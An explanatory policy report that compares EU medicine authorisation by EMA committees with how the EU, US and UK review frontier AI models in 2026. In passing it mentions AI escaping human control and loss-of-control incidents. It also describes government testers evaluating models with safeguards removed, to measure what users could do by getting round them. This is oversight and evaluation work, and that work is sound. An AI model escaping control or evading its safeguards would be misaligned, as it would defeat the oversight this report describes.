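# Reviewing frontier AI models with expert committees modelled on the European Medicines Agency

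## The European Medicines Agency and the idea of copying it for AI

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the scientific assessment of medicines in the European Union. A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug across the EU sends its trial results to the agency. A committee of experts from the member states studies them and gives an opinion, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then grants or refuses permission to sell the drug. Several researchers and people in the AI industry have proposed that governments license the most capable AI models before release, much as they license drugs. Their usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The EMA does similar work but is organised rather differently, in ways that could suit AI better in some respects and worse in others.

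### How the EU authorises a medicine

A company may not sell a medicine in the EU without a legal permission called a marketing authorisation, however good its data. There are two main ways to get one. In the central procedure, the company applies once to the EMA and receives a single authorisation that holds in every member state. For other products, it applies to the member states' own medicines regulators, the national competent authorities ("national agencies" for short), which authorise medicines for their own markets.

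The central procedure is compulsory for medicines made by certain biotechnological processes, such as recombinant DNA; for advanced therapies, which work through genes, cells or tissues; and for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. It is also compulsory for new active substances against AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders, diabetes, auto-immune diseases and viral diseases. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of a new medicines law, contains the same list of diseases. Companies can use the central procedure for other products if they can show a significant therapeutic, scientific or technical innovation, or that EU-wide authorisation would benefit patients. National agencies can still authorise most generic copies, even copies of centrally authorised drugs. The EMA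 therefore mainly reviews newer and less familiar products, for which a single national agency is least likely to have all the specialists it needs.

The agency is based in Amsterdam. An executive director runs it, and a management board appoints the director and adopts the budget. Each member state has one seat on the board, the Commission and the European Parliament have two each, and a few more go to representatives of patients, health professionals and veterinarians. Most of the agency's income comes from fees that companies pay. Its legal task is to coordinate "the existing scientific resources put at its disposal by Member States". In practice, the secretariat in Amsterdam organises the work and gives technical support, while most of the people who read the trial data work for national agencies.

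The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), one of the agency's scientific committees, is solely responsible for its opinions on human medicines. Two CHMP members, the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, each lead a separate assessment of the application, and the full committee then adopts an opinion on the medicine's quality, safety and efficacy. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the opinion covers whether the medicine should be approved, the recommended conditions of use, the agreed wording of the information for doctors and patients, and any further data the company must supply after approval.

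The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) deals with managing and monitoring the risks of medicines. Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of side effects by regulators and companies once a medicine is in use. The PRAC's work starts earlier, during the assessment, when its members review the company's risk management plan. This plan describes how the company will limit the important risks and learn more about the uncertain ones. The members may also ask for safety studies to be done after authorisation.

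The European Commission, rather than either committee, takes the legal decision to authorise a medicine, after receiving the CHMP's opinion. It should grant an authorisation only after the agency has carried out its scientific evaluation, and it has no scientific assessment of its own to put in place of the experts'.

### The reform of EU medicines law

The rules behind this structure are about to change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) opened the process in April 2023, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement in December 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the EU published the two new acts in its Official Journal on 3 December. Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 covers the EMA and the central procedure, and Directive (EU) 2026/2649 covers medicines more generally. Both enter into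 force on 23 December 2026 and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Until then, the EMA will assess new medicines largely under the 2004 regulation.

A few provisions apply from 23 December. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) lists among them new tools against medicine shortages, a reward for developers of priority antimicrobials, and closer cooperation between the EMA and regulators abroad. Regulatory sandboxes also start on that date. These are supervised trials of adapted rules for innovative medicines that companies could not develop under the ordinary rules.

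The change to the committees comes with the main body of the law. EMA describes it as a reduction from five scientific committees for human medicines to two, the CHMP and the PRAC. However, EMA (2026) lists six such committees on its website, plus one for veterinary medicines. The figure of five presumably leaves out the herbal committee, which becomes a working group. The other three that go deal with advanced therapies, orphan medicines and medicines for children. When the Commission first proposed the change, Pink Sheet's *EU Proposes To Chop EMA Committees, Drop Five-Year Renewals* reported that specialists from the other committees would move into working parties and a "pool of experts" advising the two that remain. Patients and health professionals will have more seats on both.

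Legislators are betting that a general committee with specialists on call can judge a gene therapy or a children's medicine as well as a standing specialist committee can. EPTRI, which has an obvious stake, lists the loss of dedicated, permanent paediatric expertise inside the EMA as a remaining problem. The legislators do not seem to have been entirely sure either, because the compromise text requires the management board to report, four and ten years after the new rules start to apply, on how far specialists took part in work on children's medicines, orphan medicines and advanced therapies, and on how national and external experts divided that work. The first report would come around the end of 2032. An AI review body would face the same choice early on, because people who can test a model's skill at breaking into computer networks can seldom judge whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

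The time limit for a standard assessment falls from 210 days to 180, excluding time spent waiting for the company to answer the CHMP's questions. With that waiting time included, an assessment under the present rules usually lasts about a year, so the 30-day cut is roughly a twelfth of the total. The CHMP can still ask for an extension. The limit for an accelerated assessment, open to medicines of major interest for public health, stays at 150 days, so a company that qualifies will gain 30 days over the standard timetable instead of the present 60. For some medicines that address an unmet medical need or a public health emergency, the agency may also offer a phased review, in which it examines complete packages of data one at a time before the whole application is ready.

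The law will also extend the compulsory central list to nearly every medicine whose active substance is new to the EU when the law starts to apply, whatever disease it treats. Authorisations will run for an unlimited period by default, and companies will no longer have to seek renewal unless the agency's committees require it on safety grounds. The EMA presents this as removing an unnecessary burden, but it also makes the agency more dependent on continuous monitoring to catch medicines whose risks turn out worse than the trials suggested.

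### Frontier models and approval regulation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a chemistry experiment. As newer models become more capable, a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now, even though nobody has altered it.

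People who want a check before release worry that a frontier model could help users carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could act in ways its developer did not intend or notice. They also point out that a release can be hard to undo. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall every copy. They add that a developer testing its own model has a commercial reason to find it ready, just as a pharmaceutical company has a commercial reason to judge its own drug favourably. Opponents answer that licensing would delay useful products and favour large firms that can afford the paperwork, and that nobody yet knows which tests a model should pass.

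Medicines are subject to approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define as regulation that combines "experimental minima with government licensure conditioned partially or fully upon that experimentation". This means the state requires a minimum of experiments on the product, forbids its sale without a licence, and bases the licensing decision at least partly on the experiments. EU medicines law fits this definition closely. The application must contain the prescribed studies, the CHMP checks them against the legal requirements, and a medicine cannot lawfully be sold without an authorisation.

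The definition helps sort proposals for AI, many of which contain only part of it. If a developer lets a government institute test a model but may release it whatever the result, there are experiments but no licence. A duty to register a model before release is closer to a licence without experiments. A law that makes developers publish their own test results may require a lot of experimentation, but it leaves the release decision to the company. Each of these could be worthwhile, but none gives the reviewer the EMA's leverage over applicants, which comes from the power to keep a product off the market until the evidence is good enough. That power affects companies long before they apply. They ask the EMA for scientific advice on designing their trials because they know that they may be refused authorisation if a trial is badly designed.

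Carpenter and Ezell, both of Harvard University, conclude that approval regulation, "simplistically applied", would be a poor match for the risks of frontier AI, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. They do not rule it out, and argue that better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the difficulties.

### The FDA and the EMA as models

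Their title reflects the public debate, which has mostly been about "an FDA for AI". In May 2026 the White House also compared the review of AI models with the FDA's work. For many purposes the choice of agency makes no difference, because the FDA and the EMA both practise approval regulation and demand clinical trials. They differ in who assesses a medicine and who decides whether to approve it.

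The FDA is a single US federal agency that relies chiefly on its own staff to review an application and makes the decision itself. It can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, but for most products it does not have to, and the committee's advice is not binding. In the EU, committee review is obligatory and central to the process. National agencies employ most of the assessors, the CHMP weighs their work and adopts the opinion, and the Commission issues the authorisation.

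An agency that employs its own reviewers can train them for years, keep them on one kind of product and hold them to one standard, and it is clearly responsible for its mistakes. But it has to recruit them all in competition with the industry it regulates. The European system can draw on specialists in many countries without hiring them away, and because several national agencies take part, no single government's regulator decides alone. However, the EMA can coordinate only expertise that already exists. It depends on national agencies that do their own regulatory work, and a similar body for AI would need comparable organizations to draw on.

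The European model would let an AI regulator borrow assessors from other institutions, an advantage that the slogan "an FDA for AI" tends to obscure. People who can test a frontier model well are scarce, and they are spread over government institutes, universities, private testing firms and the developers themselves. A government that wanted its own FDA for AI would have to bring a large part of that workforce into one agency. A committee with borrowed assessors could start sooner, but it would find independence harder to maintain because those assessors have other employers and interests.

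The European model addresses who should assess products, how to keep assessors impartial, how to settle their disagreements, and who takes responsibility for the decision. But copying the EMA instead of the FDA would not answer the main objections to approval regulation for AI. If the product is hard to define, it is as hard for a committee of national experts to define as for a federal agency. Nor would a committee be better able to assess harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

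No published proposal appears to base the review of frontier models on the EMA itself. The comparison therefore has to be made by asking what problem each part of the European system solves for medicines, how well it has solved it, and whether a review of AI models has the same problem. The parts differ in how much legal force they need. Two assessment teams working separately, or a public register of experts' interests, could improve even a voluntary review, but a conditional authorisation has little effect unless the regulator can refuse or withdraw permission to sell. How much of the system a government could copy today therefore depends on the powers its AI reviewers already have.

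## How governments review frontier models in 2026

In 2026, a developer can release a frontier model in the EU, the US or the UK without first getting a licence for it. Government bodies do examine these models, sometimes closely and before release, but they do so by agreement with the developer or under laws that let officials intervene without requiring the developer to delay release. The EU has the broadest legal powers and a panel of experts that at first sight resembles the CHMP. The US and UK governments rely mostly on tests that developers agree to, and a few US states have begun to regulate how developers manage risk.

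### The EU's Scientific Panel

The EU's 2024 AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and threats to their fundamental rights. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, therefore has to consider a wider range of harms than its US counterparts.

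A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, and it must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it by May 2026, but Meta had not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The AI Office thus receives a good deal of material about each model, but the AI Act has no step at which a provider submits an application with its data and waits for a decision, as a drug company does.

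The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the most that the rules allow. They serve renewable two-year terms under rules on independence and nationality, and most work at universities. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, they support the AI Office on general-purpose models by warning it of possible systemic risks, helping to develop evaluation methods and advising on which models belong in the systemic-risk class. They also help national market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI products on sale comply with the law.

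The panel's main formal instrument is the qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send an alert to the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the whole panel (31 votes at full strength) must vote to issue it. The alert must give reasons, and the AI Office can ask for more information. Once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use any of its enforcement powers or close the alert. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and a small group of panel members advises on the measures.

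The Commission may appoint a rapporteur for a panel task, who must go through the AI Office to get documents from a provider. At least a third of the panel, 20 members at full strength, must first authorise the request. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office weighs this against the provider's trade secrets, again within two weeks of a complete request. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission to formally demand the documents from the provider. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task see the documents, for a limited time, and the AI Office can still withhold them if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem.

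A drug company that answers the CHMP's questions slowly delays its own product, because the time limit for the assessment stops running until it replies. An AI developer can keep its model on sale while the panel waits for its documents, so a slow reply does not delay its product.

The panel only advises, so it cannot block or delay a model's release or order further tests. The AI Office may close an alert without acting on it. The panel seems to respond to events as much as it reviews individual products. On 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. The agenda also covered how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The CHMP, by contrast, meets to decide on particular applications, so its members must reach a view on each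 product even if nothing has gone wrong.

### The AI Office's enforcement powers

In the EU system, the AI Office holds the legal powers. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm note WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. An EU amendment postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this date.

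Christoph describes the powers as an escalating sequence:

- **Documents (Article 91).** The AI Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model.
- **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the panel has issued an alert about systemic risks, the Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint panel members to do the work, and it can require access through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model, or to the source code.
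- **Measures (Article 93).** The Office can require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it evaluates a model or requires measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. These powers are backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

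A regulator that can take a product off the market has much of the leverage of a licensing authority, but it has to initiate action. The CHMP can recommend refusal if the company has not shown that its medicine works and is acceptably safe. The AI Office has to establish a breach or a serious risk itself, from documents it has requested and tests it has organised, probably while people are already using the model. A recall would also achieve little once a model's weights were public.

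The Office intends to start by talking with providers and to use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Office's first tool of choice. The Office had already held these talks for a year and expected them to continue, and perhaps intensify, after 2 August.

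Staffing may be another reason for caution. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. In May, Christoph had judged the Office badly under-resourced, citing a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who sits on the Scientific Panel, as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

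Christoph sees the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously. The AI Office could have a similar effect with a few well-chosen requests for documents, although it has less enforcement experience and fewer people than the team behind those cases.

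### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

The US government came close to proposing approval regulation for AI, at least in its public statements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order that would set out a process for future models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

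Officials drafted a far weaker order than this. It asked developers to let the government see their most capable models before release, and it stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing scheme. Even so, it nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. President Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

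That morning David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had called the president. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become licensing in practice and slow American companies down. Other people around the president wanted more oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted the order signed, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had called for mandatory testing.

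The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that the delay was a real drawback, because a developer that took part would release its model later than one that did not. They also doubted that government testers could keep up with new releases. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months.

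Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from the May draft. The order cut the window for government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14, and it added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the industry because Trump had otherwise signed practically the same document. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also describes the two texts as nearly identical.

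Thirty days is a seventh of the 210 days the EMA has for a standard assessment. It is also a maximum, with no pauses like those the EMA allows while a drug company answers questions.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests and scoring rules, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process must also produce a threshold, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government for this decision while a model is still in development.

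The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally good tool. The order sets no date for the public release.

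The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for a licensing scheme. Congress could still pass a law requiring tests before release, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents this as an option for legislators.

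If the NSA finds that a model is extremely good at breaking into networks, the order designates it a covered frontier model, but the developer may still release it. This makes sense if the purpose is to give defenders a head start, but it falls far short of Hassett's "proven safe". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* objects harshly that a model that goes first to the NSA for classified evaluation has not passed a safety review, and has merely entered one country's intelligence apparatus before anyone else could use it. That seems a fair description of what the NSA decides, though a bank or hospital that repairs its software a few weeks early is still better protected.

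The order's scope is also narrow. Its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, the agencies could set narrow criteria for covered models, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

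The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, while nobody outside the process with the relevant technical expertise can catch mistakes. The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres work for government agencies under agreements that restrict outside work, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would bring the US review closer to the European system for medicines, in which the people who assess a product are separate from the institution that makes the legal decision. An extra assessor would take up some of a 30-day window, but the Federation considers this manageable because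 the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and staff.

The administration has also acted outside the voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and Congress may want to consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to cooperate. After the suspension, developers may not see requests for early access as entirely optional. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the US arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

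### The August framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order's outline into a working framework. White House staff went through the finished text with selected companies on 4 August. The government had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. The second term could cover more than the cyber capabilities in the executive order, which would give the government more discretion over which models it asks to see. Many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to fall outside the framework.

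The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open-source AI, took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). One practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American review has little influence over foreign developers, who could publish their weights anyway. But the exemption leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most, because their developers cannot add safeguards to them or switch them off after release.

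The framework also requires the government, during the 30 days, to store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access. These rules address an obvious worry for developers, who would be handing over some of their most valuable property. Officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

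On 4 August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they planned to release. Medicines regulators have the same concern, because a trial is informative only if patients later receive the product it tested. Testing a nearly finished model gives the government more relevant results than testing an early one, but leaves the developer less time to correct any problems the reviewers find.

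### Government testing by agreement

The US government was testing frontier models well before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. Its predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, the day before Hassett's remark, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

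NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the tests work. CAISI can evaluate models before release and keep assessing them afterwards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, such as the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers can then measure what the model could do if a user found a way round those safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

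These arrangements probably come closest to the EMA's scientific work, since outside specialists examine the product before its public release. They go further in one respect, because CAISI runs its own tests, whereas the CHMP's assessors mostly read the results of company-run trials. CAISI reports its findings to the developer, and NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI cannot compel a company to take part.

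Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the May draft of the order largely as an extension of CAISI's work with some added coordination. In the signed version, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the order depends on that classification. CAISI has the most experienced civilian testers in the US government but does not control the classification. Its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce.

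The UK's comparable body is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests models with the developers' cooperation, and the government said at the start that it would not be a regulator. In late 2024 the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined each model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and published reports on both. The UK and US also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on shared evaluation methods and includes the EU, Japan and South Korea among its other members. If those methods become good enough for one country's testers to rely on another's results,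 governments could divide the work, as national agencies already do for the EMA.

### State laws and the Illinois audits

While federal review stayed voluntary, several US states passed binding laws, starting with California's Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's approach as trusting frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws that also cover incident reporting. A company can break such a law by not publishing its safety framework, but it does not need the state's permission to release a model.

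In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits will be the only review described here that routinely requires developers to have outsiders check their work.

The Illinois audit applies to the company and takes place once a year. New models appear much more often, so a developer could release a model and replace it between two audits. The nearest equivalent in medicines regulation is probably the inspection of a drug factory, which checks whether the company follows proper procedures, while others assess each drug. Such inspections are useful, since a regulator that trusts a company's procedures can spend less time rechecking its data. But the EMA's system includes both inspections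 and product assessments, while Illinois will have only the audit.

The table compares these reviews with an EMA assessment under the rules in force in 2026.

| Review | Legal force | Scope of risk | Time | Reviewers | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA assessment | Compulsory; no sale without authorisation | Quality, safety and efficacy of one medicine | 210 days, or about a year with pauses | CHMP and assessors from national agencies | Public assessment report |
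| EU AI Office and Scientific Panel | Binding duties, fines and possible recall; no licence | Systemic risks | No fixed period; two weeks to handle an alert | AI Office staff, with advice from 60 experts | Panel opinions, except confidential material |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Cyber capabilities; "national security risks" in the August framework | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA Director and officials from several agencies | None required |
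| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | National security | No fixed period; before and after release | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | None required |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Mainly security risks, including cyber and biological | By arrangement with the developer | Institute staff | Some test reports |
| Illinois audits | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 | The developer's risk management | Once a year | Independent auditors | Developer's safety framework |

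## How rapporteurs take an application to a committee opinion

The CHMP adopts its opinions as a body, but the other members rely on the rapporteur and co-rapporteur, who lead separate teams that study a company's trial data and report back. These two members can therefore sway the outcome. Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, pointed out in her July 2019 *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* that the people who write the draft reports could strongly influence what the committee debates. The EMA therefore has detailed rules on who may lead an assessment and how the other members check the work.

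### Choosing the rapporteurs

EU law requires the committee to appoint one of its members as rapporteur for each application, and allows it to appoint a second as co-rapporteur. A full application for a new medicine gets both, who come from different national delegations and rank equally despite their titles. A generic copy gets only a rapporteur. In March 2025 the EMA also began piloting a single rapporteur for certain biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. So the EMA pays for a second team mainly when the product is unfamiliar.

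The process starts when a company sends the EMA a letter of intent, about seven months before it applies. The committee appoints the rapporteurs no earlier than six months before the planned application. A company that wants to apply in December sends its letter by May, and the committee appoints the rapporteurs at its June meeting.

In *CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur/peer reviewer appointment in the centralised procedure*, Janiak (2017) describes how members bid for the work. Each month the committee's secretariat sends members a list of upcoming applications. Members have two weeks to rank the ones they would like to lead and name the assessors they would use. The secretariat wants at least three bids from three different national agencies, which is enough for two rapporteurs and a peer reviewer, who checks their reports. If too few members bid, it approaches those who already lead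 work on similar products. EMA staff compare the proposed teams, and the committee chairs choose among them. Before an appointment becomes final, the secretariat checks that the member's declared interests do not rule it out.

The criteria in the EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles* (2025) concern the team more than its leader. The EMA looks for scientific competence in the relevant field, including statistics and risk management, and for experience of assessing similar applications on time. Team members should complement each other, and their agency needs a system for checking the quality of its reports. Individual assessors should have deep expertise in their subject, preferably with direct experience, such as running clinical trials or inspecting factories. If two teams are equally good, the EMA spreads the work evenly.

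A review body for AI could copy the bidding almost unchanged. If fewer than three institutions bid to assess a new model's ability to help with biological weapons, the government would know months before the planned release that it lacked the expertise for two independent reports.

### Keeping advice apart from assessment

Before a company applies, it can ask the EMA how to design its trials. According to the European Ombudsman, companies had received such advice on about two-thirds of the medicines that reached the application stage. Two members of the 24-member Scientific Advice Working Party act as coordinators, and each prepares a report with a team of experts. The working party drafts the advice from these reports, and the CHMP adopts it. The advice binds neither the company nor the EMA.

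The EMA told the Ombudsman that companies benefit from following the advice. Of those that followed it, 15% failed to get their medicine approved, compared with 25% of all applicants. Some of this difference may arise because companies organised enough to follow advice probably also run better trials.

The Ombudsman opened her inquiry because a coordinator could later become a rapporteur for the same medicine. In 2017 and 2018 this happened in about 10% of evaluations, and in one case each year both rapporteurs had been coordinators. Such a rapporteur has to judge the results of a trial they helped design. If the design was poor, they must in effect admit to having given poor advice.

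The EMA replied that qualified experts are scarce in some fields, so excluding any of them could harm public health. Nearly all the national authorities and industry representatives that responded to the Ombudsman's consultation agreed. They added that using the same experts kept the EMA's position consistent, and that both the advice and the opinion were collective decisions anyway. Many academics and civil society organisations disagreed, fearing that experts would feel bound by their earlier advice or worry about their reputations if they changed their minds.

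O'Reilly did not find that any assessment had been biased. But she thought people who had given specific advice would naturally be reluctant to depart from it, and she wanted to avoid even the appearance of bias. She suggested that the EMA separate the advising and assessing roles as far as possible, make sure that at least one rapporteur had played no prominent part in the advice, and publish its reasons whenever it could not find anyone else.

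The EMA wrote most of this into its appointment rules in February 2025, more than five years later, citing the Ombudsman and case law. In principle, someone who coordinated scientific advice on a product can no longer be a rapporteur for it. The EMA can make an exception for one of the two rapporteurs, but only if no other member has comparable expertise. The rule's wording covers the coordinators but not the assessors who worked under them, so some of the people who worked on a company's scientific advice could still assess its application.

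Evaluators of AI models will probably face the same problem more often. CAISI already tests unreleased models and tells developers what it finds so they can improve the models. If the US introduced licensing and CAISI assessed the applications, its staff would be judging safeguards they had helped repair and results from tests they had recommended. An evaluator who told a developer which cyber tests to run may be slow to accept that those tests missed a dangerous skill.

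A complete ban on such double roles would be a problem, because AI testing has few experts and developers need their advice. Drug companies can follow established trial designs, but the methods for testing frontier models are still changing. That is also a reason to want a second opinion from someone who did not choose the method. It seems sensible to copy the EMA's compromise by letting one team include the developer's former advisers and staffing the other with people who had no part in designing the developer's tests. Publishing a test that the developer later used should not count as advice, because the rule would then exclude most of the field.

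### The 210 active days

The two teams assess the application separately, and each writes its own report, normally by day 80 of the assessment. EMA's template for the report, *(Co)Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), has chapters on the medicine's quality, laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials and the risk management plan, followed by an assessment of benefits against risks. The rapporteur must also sort the problems into "major objections", which rule out approval as things stand, and "other concerns". A report with no major objections can still make approval depend on satisfactory answers to the other concerns.

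During these first weeks, the rapporteurs can recommend inspecting a factory or trial site. If the committee agrees, national inspectors carry out the inspection. Meanwhile, two PRAC members assess the risk management plan. The reports then go to every member of the CHMP and the PRAC, along with draft questions for the company.

At what EMA describes as a key point in the evaluation, peer reviewers from the CHMP look at how the two teams did their work and whether their arguments are sound. The teams, the peer reviewers and other members then meet to discuss all the comments and merge the two reports into one. The full committee debates the merged report, sometimes adds its own concerns, and adopts it with a list of questions by day 120.

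The time limit then stops running while the company answers. This first clock stop usually lasts three months. The rapporteurs assess the answers, both committees comment again, and by day 180 the CHMP usually adopts a shorter list of outstanding issues. A second clock stop follows, usually for one month.

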